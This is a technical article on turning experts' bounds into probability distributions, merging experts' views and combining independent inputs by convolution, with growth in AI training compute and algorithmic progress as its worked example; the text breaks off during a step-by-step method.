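# Combining bounded expert estimates by convolution, and what correlated inputs do to the result

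## Forecasts built from several uncertain inputs

Many quantities are hard to estimate directly but easy to break into parts. The cost of an aircraft programme is the sum of the costs of the airframe, the engines and the software. A child's dose of a contaminant in food is its concentration multiplied by the amount eaten. To forecast such a quantity, a forecaster treats the parts as inputs, asks experts for a low and a high bound on each one, turns each pair of bounds into a probability distribution, and adds or multiplies the distributions. Some experts mean their bounds as absolute limits. Others mean percentiles, such as a low bound that the true value has only a 5% chance of falling below.

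If the inputs are independent, convolution gives the exact distribution of their sum. If they share a cause or a trend, the true distribution can be much wider or narrower than the one convolution gives. Many forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are a simple case of this problem because they multiply just two inputs, the growth in the computing power that developers use to train AI models and the rate at which better methods reduce the need for it.

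### Some probability

Suppose a bus is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten minutes. The probability density of the waiting time is the probability per minute around each value. Here it is 0.1 per minute between 0 and 10 minutes, and zero everywhere else. A distribution with a constant density over a range is called uniform. Probabilities are areas under the density, not the density itself, so the chance of waiting between two and five minutes is 3 × 0.1, or 30%.

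The cumulative distribution gives, for each value, the chance that the quantity is at or below it. A percentile is the value at which that chance reaches a given level. *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the example of a programme to buy 32 drones, with a minimum, a most likely and a maximum cost for each of seven elements. GAO simulates the total cost by drawing a random cost for each element, adding the draws and repeating this thousands of times. In the resulting cumulative distribution, the programme has about a 15% chance of costing $2.47 billion or less. The 50th percentile, or median, is $2.61 billion, and the 80th is $2.79 billion, which is the budget a manager needs for an 80% chance of staying within it.

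Variance measures the spread of a quantity as its average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. A bet that pays $9 or $11 with equal chance and one that pays $0 or $20 with equal chance both have a mean of $10, but their variances are 1 and 100.

These ideas describe one quantity at a time. The distribution of one input taken alone is called its marginal distribution. With two quantities, it also matters whether the value of one affects the probabilities for the other. Two dice are independent because a six on one doesn't change the probabilities for the other, so the chance of two sixes is 1/6 × 1/6. One die and the total of both dice are not independent, since a six on the first die rules out any total below seven.

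Correlation measures one kind of dependence, which is how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their means, divided by the product of their standard deviations. The correlation between one die and the total of that die and a second is about 0.71. Independent quantities have a correlation of zero, but a correlation of zero doesn't imply independence. For example, if a number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its correlation with its square is zero, even though the number determines the square.

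### Merging experts and combining quantities

The word "combining" covers two different tasks in the literature on expert judgement. Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*, use it for summarising several experts' distributions for the same unknown quantity as one distribution. They conclude that no single process for doing this is best in all circumstances. This task is better called merging. Combining, in the sense that matters for a sum or a product, means working out the distribution of a result from the distributions of different quantities.

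Suppose one expert thinks a growth rate lies uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6, and another thinks the same rate lies uniformly between 0.6 and 0.8. An analyst who trusts them equally can average their densities, which gives a uniform distribution from 0.4 to 0.8 for that one growth rate. Adding the two experts' values would give a number between 1.0 and 1.4, which neither expert believes and which is not an estimate of anything. If the experts had agreed exactly, averaging would have returned their shared distribution, while adding would have doubled its mean.

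Real assessments often need to merge expert judgements about one input and then combine that input with others. Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018), in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, use the example of toddlers eating chocolate made with Chinese milk powder that contained melamine. They merge the judgements of three fictional experts into one distribution for the largest share of milk powder in milk chocolate. They then calculate the worst-case dose by multiplying the concentration of melamine in the powder by the share of powder in the chocolate and the amount of chocolate eaten in a day, and dividing the result by the child's body weight.

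Merging experts' estimates prepares an input, and combining the inputs produces the forecast. Convolution applies only to the second step. Convolving three experts' estimates of the same growth rate is the wrong operation, even if the arithmetic is correct.

### From products to sums

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Despite the name, better training data also contributes to it. To put the two on one scale, researchers use effective compute, which *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research institute Epoch AI, defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency. If new methods reach the old performance with a third of the operations, the gain is 3, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations counts as 3 × 10²⁶.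 Epoch AI's economic model of automation, *GATE* (2025), uses the same idea. It measures software efficiency in effective operations per actual operation, so multiplying actual operations by software efficiency gives effective operations.

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. Write *C* for training compute and *A* for the algorithmic gain:

effective compute = *C* × *A*

log₁₀(effective compute) = log₁₀ *C* + log₁₀ *A*

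One unit on this scale is an order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten. If compute grows by a factor *c* in a year and the algorithmic gain by a factor *a*, effective compute grows by *c* × *a*, and its growth in OOM is log₁₀ *c* + log₁₀ *a*. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5× a year, or 0.7 OOM. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes 4× to 5× a year for compute and about 3× for algorithms, and arrives at more than 10× a year combined. In OOM, compute contributes 0.60 to 0.70 and algorithms 0.48, for a total of 1.08 to 1.18, or 12× to 15×.

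The step works for any number of factors. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines three by multiplying the gains from better hardware, larger investment in hardware and more efficient algorithms. It conservatively puts the resulting growth rate at about 10× a year, or one order of magnitude.

Converting growth from orders of magnitude (OOM) to a multiplicative factor preserves percentiles but not means. If growth has a 90% chance of being below 1 OOM, it has a 90% chance of being below 10×, but the average growth factor is larger than the factor obtained by converting the average in OOM. Multiplying by a single gain also assumes that the gain is the same for small and large training runs, which the GATE paper lists among its limitations.

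### The running example

Let *X* be the growth of training compute and *Y* the rate of algorithmic progress, both in OOM a year. Suppose that experts have given absolute bounds for each, and that within those bounds every value is equally likely:

- *X* is uniform on 0.4 to 0.8, which is growth of 2.5× to 6.3× a year.
- *Y* is uniform on 0.2 to 0.8, which is 1.6× to 6.3× a year.
- The forecast is *S* = *X* + *Y*, the yearly growth of effective compute.

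The density of *X* is 2.5 across its range (0.4 × 2.5 = 1), and that of *Y* is about 1.67. Their means are 0.6 and 0.5. Their standard deviations are about 0.12 and 0.17, so algorithmic progress (*Y*) is more uncertain.

These ranges are illustrative and make the arithmetic easy. The range for compute is reasonable. It includes Epoch AI's figure of 0.7 OOM and the 4× a year (0.6 OOM) that *From AGI to ASI* reports for the last decade. The range for algorithms, *Y*, is too narrow for a serious forecast in 2026. The studies behind *GATE* found that the compute needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months, or 0.23 to 0.40 OOM a year, which is near the bottom of the range. But *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year, or 0.48 to 1.78 OOM. Epoch AI's best guess of 10× a year (80% interval 2× to 50×) is 1.0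 OOM, above the highest value *Y* can take.

### What the ends and the middle leave out

Interval analysis adds the two low ends to get 0.6 and the two high ends to get 1.6. If *X* and *Y* cannot leave their ranges, *S* must lie between 0.6 and 1.6, but the method assigns no probabilities to values within that range. Benford and colleagues point out that a range that covers every possibility may also be too wide to support a decision. Here, three years at 0.6 OOM a year multiply effective compute by about 63, and three years at 1.6 multiply it by about 63,000.

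The melamine case shows how much combining the extremes of each input can overstate the likely range of the result. Interval analysis, which uses only each input's minimum and maximum, puts the worst-case dose between 11 and 66 times the tolerable daily intake. Simulating the dose from probability distributions for the inputs gives a 95% chance that it lies between 14 and 30 times. A dose of 66 times the tolerable intake is arithmetically possible, but only if the concentration, the share of powder and the amount eaten are all at their maximum and the child's body weight is at its minimum.

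Adding the midpoints instead gives 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 OOM a year, or about 12.6×. That sum is the mean of *S*, because means add whether or not the inputs are independent. But GAO's *The Need for Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis* says that a single number "provides no information about the underlying uncertainty of the estimate". A distribution packed tightly around 1.1 and one spread evenly from 0.6 to 1.6 have the same mean but would justify very different plans.

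Adding the central values of the inputs also does not always give a central value for the total. In the drone example, adding the most likely cost of every element gives $2.47 billion, which has a 15% chance of being enough. This is because costs have more room to rise than to fall. Software, the largest element, has a most likely cost of $35.5 million per aircraft, a minimum of $32.3 million and a maximum of $52.5 million. The running example avoids this problem because its uniform distributions are symmetric, but many real inputs are not.

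The 90th percentiles of *X* and *Y* are 0.76 and 0.74, but their total, 1.50, is roughly the 98th percentile of *S* if the inputs are independent. The possible pairs of values form a rectangle 0.4 wide and 0.6 high, with an area of 0.24, and independence means that probability covers it evenly. The pairs that add up to more than 1.50 fill a triangle in one corner, with two sides of 0.1 and an area of 0.005, which is 2.1% of the rectangle. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) describes the same effect for products in risk assessment, where an analyst who enters a cautious value for every independent input gets a result more cautious than intended.

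The check assumes that *X* and *Y* are independent. If they instead always fall at the same percentile as each other, their percentiles add, so 1.50 is exactly the 90th percentile of *S*. The chance of exceeding it is then 10%, nearly five times the chance under independence. The experts' bounds and the two marginal distributions are the same in both cases.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to take the second case seriously. It argues that if efficiency gains come mainly from innovations that help more at larger scale, limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress too. A forecaster who has bounds for *X* and *Y* therefore still has to work out the distribution of *S* and how much it depends on assuming that *X* and *Y* are independent.

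## Turning an expert's bounds into a probability distribution

An expert who expects training compute to grow by a factor of 2 to 6 next year has supplied two numbers, but a distribution needs a probability for every possible value. The analyst therefore has to decide what the two numbers stand for and how to spread probability around them. If other experts disagree, the analyst also has to merge their answers.

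### What the bounds mean

Growth above 8× is impossible if 2 and 6 are absolute limits, but possible if they are percentiles, with a probability that depends on which percentiles the expert meant. Suppose that growth has a lognormal distribution, so its logarithm follows the bell-shaped normal curve, and that the curve is centred halfway between the logarithms of 2 and 6.

| Meaning of "2 to 6" | Chance of growth above 8× |
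|---|---|
| Absolute limits | 0% |
| 5th and 95th percentiles | 0.6% |
| 10th and 90th percentiles | 2.5% |
| 25th and 75th percentiles | 15% |

The expert gave the same answer in every row. The analyst has to ask which row applies, because a phrase like "realistic range" doesn't make that clear.

Percentiles have a clear meaning for a growth rate, which someone can eventually measure, but bounds on a probability are harder to interpret. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, note that bounds on the probability of a one-off event can be criticised for lacking an operational definition. Many researchers still ask for them, hoping that thinking about bounds improves the best guess.

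Even a distribution with hard edges can extend beyond the expert's numbers. If 2 and 6 are the 5th and 95th percentiles of a uniform distribution, its full range is 1.78 to 6.22, because the interval from 2 to 6 holds only 90% of the probability. If they are the 10th and 90th percentiles, the range is 1.5 to 6.5.

### Five shapes for one range

We now treat 2 and 6 as absolute limits. Here *a* is the lower limit, *b* is the upper limit, *c* is the most likely value, *M* is the mean and ln is the natural logarithm. The first four shapes below have simple formulas.

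| Shape | Density at *x*, between *a* and *b* | Mean *M* | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/(b − a) | (a + b)/2 | (b − a)²/12 |
| Log-uniform | 1/(x ln(b/a)) | (b − a)/ln(b/a) | (b² − a²)/(2 ln(b/a)) − M² |
| Triangular | rises in a straight line from 0 at a to 2/(b − a) at c, then falls to 0 at b | (a + b + c)/3 | (a² + b² + c² − ab − ac − bc)/18 |
| PERT | proportional to (x − a)^s × (b − x)^(4 − s), where s = 4(c − a)/(b − a) | (a + 4c + b)/6 | (M − a)(b − M)/7 |

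The fifth, the truncated lognormal, starts from a lognormal distribution in which ln *x* has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The analyst deletes everything outside *a* and *b* and scales up what remains so that it adds to 100%. Let Φ(z) be the chance that a normal quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and let u = (ln a − μ)/σ and v = (ln b − μ)/σ. The probability that survives the cut is Z = Φ(v) − Φ(u), and then:

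density = exp(−(ln x − μ)²/(2σ²)) / (x σ √(2π) Z)

M = exp(μ + σ²/2) × [Φ(v − σ) − Φ(u − σ)] / Z

variance = exp(2μ + 2σ²) × [Φ(v − 2σ) − Φ(u − 2σ)] / Z − M²

Under a uniform distribution, intervals of equal width are equally likely, so growth is as likely to lie between 2 and 3 as between 5 and 6. Under a log-uniform distribution, intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio are equally likely, so growth is as likely to lie between 2 and 3 as between 4 and 6. The uniform distribution has a median of 4, and the log-uniform has a median of √(2 × 6), or about 3.46. This difference compounds over five years, when growth at 4× a year multiplies compute by 1,024 and growth at 3.46× multiplies it by about 500.

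In the running example, compute growth (*X*) is uniform on 0.4 to 0.8 OOM a year, so the growth factor is log-uniform on 2.5× to 6.3×, with a median of 4.0×. If the factor itself were uniform over the same range, its median would be 4.4×.

The triangular and PERT distributions also use the expert's best guess. The triangular density falls in a straight line from the best guess to zero at each limit. PERT, named after the Program Evaluation and Review Technique for project planning, is a beta distribution, which has a bounded range and can take many shapes. Its mean gives the best guess four times the weight of either limit, a convention that the expert may not share. A lognormal distribution suits growth that is the product of many small independent factors, because the sum of their logarithms is approximately normal.

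### Tails and truncation

In the next table, all five distributions run from 2 to 6. The triangular and PERT distributions use a best guess of 3. The lognormal had its 5th and 95th percentiles at 2 and 6 before the analyst truncated it at those values.

| Shape | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | 95th percentile | Chance of growth above 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.15 | 5.80 | 25.0% |
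| Log-uniform | 3.46 | 3.64 | 1.14 | 5.68 | 16.6% |
| Triangular | 3.55 | 3.67 | 0.85 | 5.23 | 8.3% |
| PERT | 3.26 | 3.33 | 0.71 | 4.63 | 1.6% |
| Truncated lognormal | 3.46 | 3.59 | 0.95 | 5.37 | 9.5% |

The medians are all between 3.2 and 4.0, but the chance of exceeding 5× is sixteen times higher under the uniform than under PERT. The uniform's lack of a best guess explains only part of this gap, because the triangular and PERT distributions use the same three numbers and their chances of exceeding 5× still differ by a factor of five. The choice of shape therefore matters much more for estimating a threshold probability than for estimating the middle of a forecast.

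Truncation has a similar effect. The untruncated lognormal has a standard deviation of 1.26 and a 13.6% chance of exceeding 5×. Truncating it at 2× and 6× removes 5% of the probability at each end and lowers the 95th percentile from 6× to 5.37×. If the expert meant 6× as a 95th percentile, the truncated distribution no longer matches the expert's estimate. It is safer to fit the percentiles first and truncate only at a limit that comes from another source, such as the number of chips that factories can make. Truncating the same lognormal at 10× would remove less than 0.1% of the probability.

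### Asking for four numbers

Much of this guesswork disappears if the expert also states a confidence level. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a structured way of questioning groups of experts, often includes that step. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol by having 76 participants in eight groups estimate 14 future quantities at Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as turtle strandings and water temperature.

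Participants first researched each question and answered it privately. They then saw how their answers compared with those of others, discussed the differences, and privately answered again. In the discussion, they shared evidence and found where they had read a question differently, but they did not have to agree. The researchers then combined the second answers mathematically. The combined group judgements were almost always better than those of individuals, and the discussion round improved both.

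The expert answers each question in four steps, giving a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and, finally, a confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* lists asking for bounds as well as a best estimate among the protocol's defences against overconfidence and anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number that comes to mind.

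If the expert is 90% sure that the true value lies between the bounds, the bounds form a 90% interval, as Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022) explain in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*. To treat them as the 5th and 95th percentiles, the analyst must also assume that half of the remaining 10% lies below the lower bound and half above the upper bound.

Experts usually state different levels of confidence for different questions, so analysts convert the intervals to a common level. The converted interval depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. Suppose an expert gives an interval of 2 to 6 with a best guess of 3.5 and 60% confidence, and the analyst wants a 90% interval. A simple linear rule multiplies the distance from the best guess to each bound by 90/60, which gives 1.25 to 7.25. A lognormal with the same 60% interval has a 90% interval of about 1.2 to 10.1.

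### How often experts' intervals contain the truth

An expert is well calibrated if their 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time, their 80% intervals 80% of the time, and so on. But people's 90% intervals typically contain the truth about half the time, according to *Overconfidence in interval estimates* by McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv.

The first experiment asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about both the technology industry and the university, so each group was expert on one topic and novice on the other. Experts were about as overconfident as novices. The middle of their intervals was closer to the truth, but their intervals were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out.

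The four-step question seems to produce less overconfidence than the three-step one. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) ran three studies with 21, 24 and 34 experts, who estimated rates of infectious disease or populations of marine invertebrates. On average, their 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time. In the two studies relevant to the comparison, overconfidence was 0.61 standard deviations lower with four steps than with three. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 1.18, so the benefit could be anything from negligible to large.

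These are group averages, and it is much harder to tell whether a particular expert is well calibrated. Analysts can include test questions with known answers, but they usually include fewer than 20. An expert whose 80% intervals contain the truth 80% of the time has only a 30% chance of scoring exactly eight out of ten, while an expert whose intervals contain it 68% of the time has a 21% chance of the same score. Dharmarathne and colleagues conclude that a formal test with enough questions to identify a well-calibrated expert may be prohibitively expensive.

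### Widening the intervals

Experts' 90% intervals often contain the true value only half the time, which is a reason to widen them. An analyst who knows this and still takes a 90% interval at face value is using a number that is probably wrong. In a forecast with several inputs, every interval could be too narrow.

It is hard to decide how much to widen an expert's interval. If errors in the logarithm of growth are normal and the expert has the centre right, intervals that contain the truth 68.1% of the time need to be 1.29 times as wide on the log scale to contain it 80% of the time, so 2 to 6 becomes 1.7 to 7.0. Intervals that contain the truth 50% of the time need to be 2.44 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time, so 2 to 6 becomes 0.9 to 13. The second correction includes the possibility that compute shrinks, which the expert may have excellent reasons to rule out.

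A fixed multiplier also makes the interval too wide if the expert has already allowed for overconfidence, and it can't correct an interval that is in the wrong place. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a discussion on a statistics blog, includes the view that overconfidence is a psychological problem. On this view, no mathematical method will fix it consistently, but changing how people approach the question might reduce it a lot.

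That makes widening more useful as a sensitivity test than as a correction. The analyst can ask the expert what would have to happen for growth to fall outside the range, then let the expert revise the range. The analyst can then run the forecast once with the revised bounds and once with the widened bounds to see whether the conclusion depends on the expert being well calibrated.

Merging several people's intervals can also reduce the usual overconfidence. Park and Budescu (2015) found this for several simple merging methods when they reanalysed two earlier datasets in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*.

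### Merging several experts on one input

Clemen and Winkler concluded that no single way of merging experts' estimates is always best. Twenty years later, *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the field and still found no consensus on an optimal method. The choice that most affects an input's width is whether to average probabilities or percentiles.

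The previous section's two experts had uniform distributions on 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.8 OOM a year. Averaging their densities, which is known as a linear pool, gave a uniform distribution from 0.4 to 0.8. Averaging their percentiles, by taking the midpoint of their 5th percentiles, of their medians and so on, gives a uniform distribution from 0.5 to 0.7. Both results have a mean of 0.6, but the linear pool is twice as wide and gives a 25% chance that growth exceeds 0.7, compared with zero for averaged percentiles.

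The difference comes from how each method treats disagreement. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, starts from a standard result:

variance of the linear pool = average variance of the experts + disagreement

Disagreement here is the average squared distance between each expert's mean and the pool's mean. In the example, each expert has a variance of 0.0033 and the disagreement is 0.01, so disagreement makes up three-quarters of the pool's variance of 0.0133. Averaging the experts' percentiles instead leaves this disagreement out of the combined variance.

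Leaving it out can be right. As McAndrew and colleagues report, a linear pool of well-calibrated forecasts is necessarily too wide, and Knüppel and Krüger (2021) quantify the excess. A little algebra shows where it comes from. For any outcome, the experts' average squared error equals the squared error of their average forecast plus their disagreement. If each expert's variance is an honest estimate of that expert's squared error, then over many questions:

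squared error of the average forecast = average variance − disagreement

The linear pool adds the experts' disagreement to their average variance when it should subtract it, so the pool's variance is too large by twice the disagreement. The formula with the subtraction can also be used to check the experts. A squared error can't be negative, so if the experts' variances are accurate, their disagreement can't exceed their average variance over many questions. If it does, their intervals are too narrow, and the extra width of a linear pool partly makes up for this.

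Averaging percentiles can also fail, by producing a range that every expert rules out. Suppose one expert is sure that growth will be between 2× and 3×, and another is sure that it will be between 5× and 6×. The averaged percentiles run from 3.5× to 4.5×. The linear pool keeps both experts' ranges and assigns no probability to the values between them. It represents their views better if they disagree about how the world works, but averaging percentiles makes more sense if they agree on that and differ through small errors of judgement.

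Both methods can give some experts more weight than others. Hanea and colleagues cite cross-validation studies in which weighting experts by their past performance beat equal weights for measurable quantities. Cross-validation tests a method on questions held back from it. Weighting by performance requires test questions, which forecasters of AI progress rarely have.

### Fitting and merging in surveys about AI

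The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI illustrates how much these choices matter in practice. It asked AI researchers when machines would reach various milestones, and each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the answers.

Earlier analysts had fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed family with two adjustable parameters, to each respondent's answers. Two parameters can match two points exactly, but generally not three. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma with curves that pass through all three points, the merged forecast barely changed, because most of the individual fits had been acceptable and the survey was large. A bad fit matters more in a panel of three experts, where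 it makes up a third of the merged forecast.

The merging method mattered much more. Earlier analysts had averaged the probabilities for each year, as in a linear pool. Adamczewski took the median probability instead, which always gave a more concentrated distribution. His median, applied to the combined answers about automating all tasks and all occupations, gave a 20% chance of automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The earlier method, applied to tasks alone, had given a 20% chance by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110.

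Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. The median is convenient, however, because taking it over the probabilities or over the years gives the same answer.

The wording of the question had an even larger effect. The earlier analysts reported an even chance of automating all tasks by 2047, but of automating all occupations only by 2116, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. Answers also depended on whether the question fixed the probability or the date. Researchers who were asked when automating all tasks would be 50% likely gave a median answer of 20 years, while those who were asked for the probability within 20 years gave a median of 30%. An analyst who wants bounds on a growth rate faces the same problem, since asking for a 90th percentile and asking for the chance of exceeding 5× may produce different distributions from the same person.

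A newer panel separates each expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three waves of LEAP, a regular survey with 339 experts. The panel is still running, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers its eighth wave. For most numerical questions, LEAP asks for 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The researchers fit a beta distribution if the quantity has limits on both sides and a gamma distribution if it has a limit on only one side, then combine these distributions with a linear pool.

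Across all such questions in the first three waves, uncertainty within experts accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between them for 51%. The within-expert share varied by question. It was 53% for the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, where the middle half of the merged distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6% of work hours. It was 41% for the share of sales of newly approved drugs that will come from AI-discovered drugs in 2030.

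By the formula above, if the experts' variances were accurate, a split this even would mean that their average forecast had almost no error. That is implausible for forecasts about 2030, so the experts' ranges are probably too narrow. The fitted tails may also be partly responsible, because Murphy and colleagues had to extrapolate beyond the 25th and 75th percentiles. Either way, an analyst who takes an input from one typical expert would leave out about half of the panel's variance, making the input's standard deviation about 30% smaller than the panel's.

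## Adding and multiplying independent inputs by numerical convolution

Once every input has a distribution, the analyst can calculate the forecast's distribution. Convolution does this exactly for independent inputs, but the integral it requires has a simple solution for only a few distribution shapes. For the rest, a computer approximates the integral on a grid or uses random sampling instead.

### The formulas for a sum and a product

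Two dice can total 4 in three ways: 1 and 3, 2 and 2, or 3 and 1. Each has a chance of 1/36, so the chance of a total of 4 is 3/36. Convolution extends this calculation to quantities that can take any value in a range.

Let *X* and *Y* be any two independent inputs, with sum *S*, and let F_X(x) be the chance that *X* is at or below x. Suppose that *Y* has the value t. Then *S* is at or below s exactly when *X* is at or below s − t. Because the inputs are independent, the chance of this is F_X(s − t), and knowing that *Y* equals t doesn't change it. Averaging over all the values that *Y* can take gives the cumulative distribution of the sum:

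F_S(s) = ∫ F_X(s − t) dF_Y(t)

The term dF_Y(t) is the probability that *Y* lies in a tiny interval around t. If *Y* has a density f_Y, this is f_Y(t) dt, and differentiating with respect to s gives the density of the sum:

f_S(s) = ∫ f_X(s − t) f_Y(t) dt

The same argument works for the product *Z* = *X* × *Y* of two positive inputs. If *Y* has the value t, then *Z* is at or below z exactly when *X* is at or below z/t:

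F_Z(z) = ∫ F_X(z/t) dF_Y(t)

f_Z(z) = ∫ (1/t) f_X(z/t) f_Y(t) dt

In the product formulas, t runs over all positive values. Andrade, Stern and Pereira (2018), in *Bayesian test of significance for conditional independence*, print the first formula with an integral that stops at t = z, which omits cases where *Y* is above z and *X* is below 1. The formulas require both inputs to be positive because dividing by a negative t reverses the inequality. Williamson, in *Probabilistic Arithmetic*, handles inputs of either sign by splitting each into a positive and a negative part, convolving the parts and recombining the results. Growth factors don't need this step because they stay positive even when compute shrinks.

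For growth forecasts, the analyst can convolve the growth factors with the product formula or convert them to OOM and use the sum formula. Both methods give the same probabilities. If the factors are independent and lognormal, their product is also lognormal, and the means and variances of their logarithms add. For example, if two such factors each have a 90% interval of 2 to 6, their product has a 90% interval of 5.5 to 26, whereas multiplying the endpoints gives 4 to 36. Andrade and colleagues use the lognormal case to check a numerical method.

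An analyst estimating the combined compute of two companies would need the sum of two lognormals, which has no such formula. Regan, Ferson and Berleant (2003) point out in *Equivalence of methods for uncertainty propagation of real-valued random variables* that the convolution integral has an exact solution only for simple distributions, such as uniform ones.

### The running example, solved exactly

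In the running example, compute growth (*X*) is uniform on 0.4 to 0.8 OOM a year and algorithmic progress (*Y*) is uniform on 0.2 to 0.8. The product of their densities is therefore 1/0.4 × 1/0.6 = 1/0.24 where both inputs are in range, and zero elsewhere. The density of *S* at s is 1/0.24 times the length of the range of *X* values for which *Y* = s − *X* is between 0.2 and 0.8.

At s = 0.7, *X* can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.5, an interval of length 0.1, because a larger *X* would require *Y* to be below 0.2. The length grows with s until s = 1.0, where the whole range of *X* is possible. The length then stays at 0.4 until s = 1.2, after which it shrinks because low values of *X* would require *Y* to be above 0.8.

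| Value of s | Density of *S* |
|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.0 | (s − 0.6)/0.24 |
| 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.67 |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | (1.6 − s)/0.24 |

The two flat densities have produced a trapezium. Each sloping side holds a third of the probability, and so does the flat top.

Integrating this density gives the chance that *S* is at or below s, which is (s − 0.6)²/0.48 for s up to 1.0. Setting this to 5% gives s = 0.755, and by symmetry the 95th percentile is 1.445. The central 90% of the forecast runs from 0.755 to 1.445 OOM a year, or 5.7× to 28×. Adding the inputs' own 5th and 95th percentiles would give a range of 0.65 to 1.55, which is 30% wider.

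The chance that *S* exceeds 1.4, which means growth of more than 25× a year, is (1.6 − 1.4)²/0.48, or 8.3%. Variances of independent inputs add, so the variance of *S* is 0.0133 + 0.0300 = 0.0433 and its standard deviation is 0.208.

A common shortcut is to approximate the sum's distribution with a normal curve that has the same mean and standard deviation. Here the normal curve gives a 7.5% chance of exceeding 1.4, which is close to the convolution result. But it also gives a 0.8% chance of exceeding 1.6, even though the experts' bounds rule out values that high.

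### The same sum on a coarse grid

Numerical convolution divides each input's range into cells and treats all the probability in a cell as if it were at the midpoint, because a computer can't store a continuous density. With a step of 0.2, *X* has two cells with midpoints 0.5 and 0.7, each with probability 1/2. *Y* has three cells with midpoints 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, each with probability 1/3. Because *X* and *Y* are independent, each pair of cells has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

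| | *Y* = 0.3 | *Y* = 0.5 | *Y* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X* = 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| *X* = 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The sums 0.8 and 1.4 each appear once, and 1.0 and 1.2 each appear twice. On the grid, *S* therefore takes the values 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 with probabilities 1/6, 2/6, 2/6 and 1/6.

The mean is 1.1, which is correct, but the variance is too small:

(0.3² + 2 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.1² + 0.3²)/6 = 0.0367

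The exact variance is 0.0433. The grid's variance is 0.0067 too low because the calculation moved all the probability in each cell to the midpoint. A uniform distribution over a cell has a variance of step²/12, which is 0.2²/12 = 0.0033 here, and the calculation discarded this amount once for *X* and once for *Y*. A step of 0.02 would make the error 100 times smaller.

The analyst could add step²/12 back to the variance for each input, but only if the density is flat within each cell. For a smooth bell-shaped density, the variance instead comes out too large by about step²/12, because more of the probability in each cell lies on the side nearer the centre and moving it to the midpoint pushes it outward. A smaller step reduces the error in both cases.

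Thresholds that fall on a grid value also need care. On the coarse grid, the chance that *S* exceeds 1.4 is zero, while the chance that it is at least 1.4 is 16.7%. The exact answer is halfway between, at 8.3%, because the grid's value of 1.4 stands for all cases in which both inputs are between 0.6 and 0.8. In those cases the true sum is spread symmetrically from 1.2 to 1.6, so half of the 16.7% belongs above 1.4.

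The result from a midpoint grid does not show how large these errors are. They can be bounded by running the calculation twice, first with each cell's probability at its lower end and then at its upper end. The true distribution must lie between the two results. The insurance-loss software library aggregate offers both versions for this purpose, according to its documentation, *Numerical Methods and FFT Convolution*, but rounds to the nearest grid point by default. In the running example, the lower ends give sums from 0.6 to 1.2 and the upper ends give sums from 1.0 to 1.6. The chance of exceeding 1.4 is therefore between 0% and 16.7%, a range too wide to be useful at this step size.

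### Keeping the true distribution inside bounds

Williamson and Downs (1990), in *Probabilistic arithmetic. I*, built a general method on this idea of enclosing the answer. Williamson explains in his thesis that most earlier numerical methods let the analyst shrink the error by using more points but gave no guaranteed bounds on the error in a particular calculation. The new method carries a lower and an upper version of each distribution through every step. For independent inputs it works as follows:

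1. Discretise. Divide the probability scale from 0 to 1 into N equal steps, and find the range of values that each step covers. The input becomes N intervals, each with probability 1/N.
2. Combine all pairs. Add the lower ends of each pair of intervals, and add the upper ends. This produces N² intervals, each with probability 1/N².
3. Sort. Put the N² lower ends in ascending order, and do the same separately for the N² upper ends.
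4. Condense. Divide each sorted list into N blocks of N values. Keep the smallest value from each block of lower ends and the largest from each block of upper ends.

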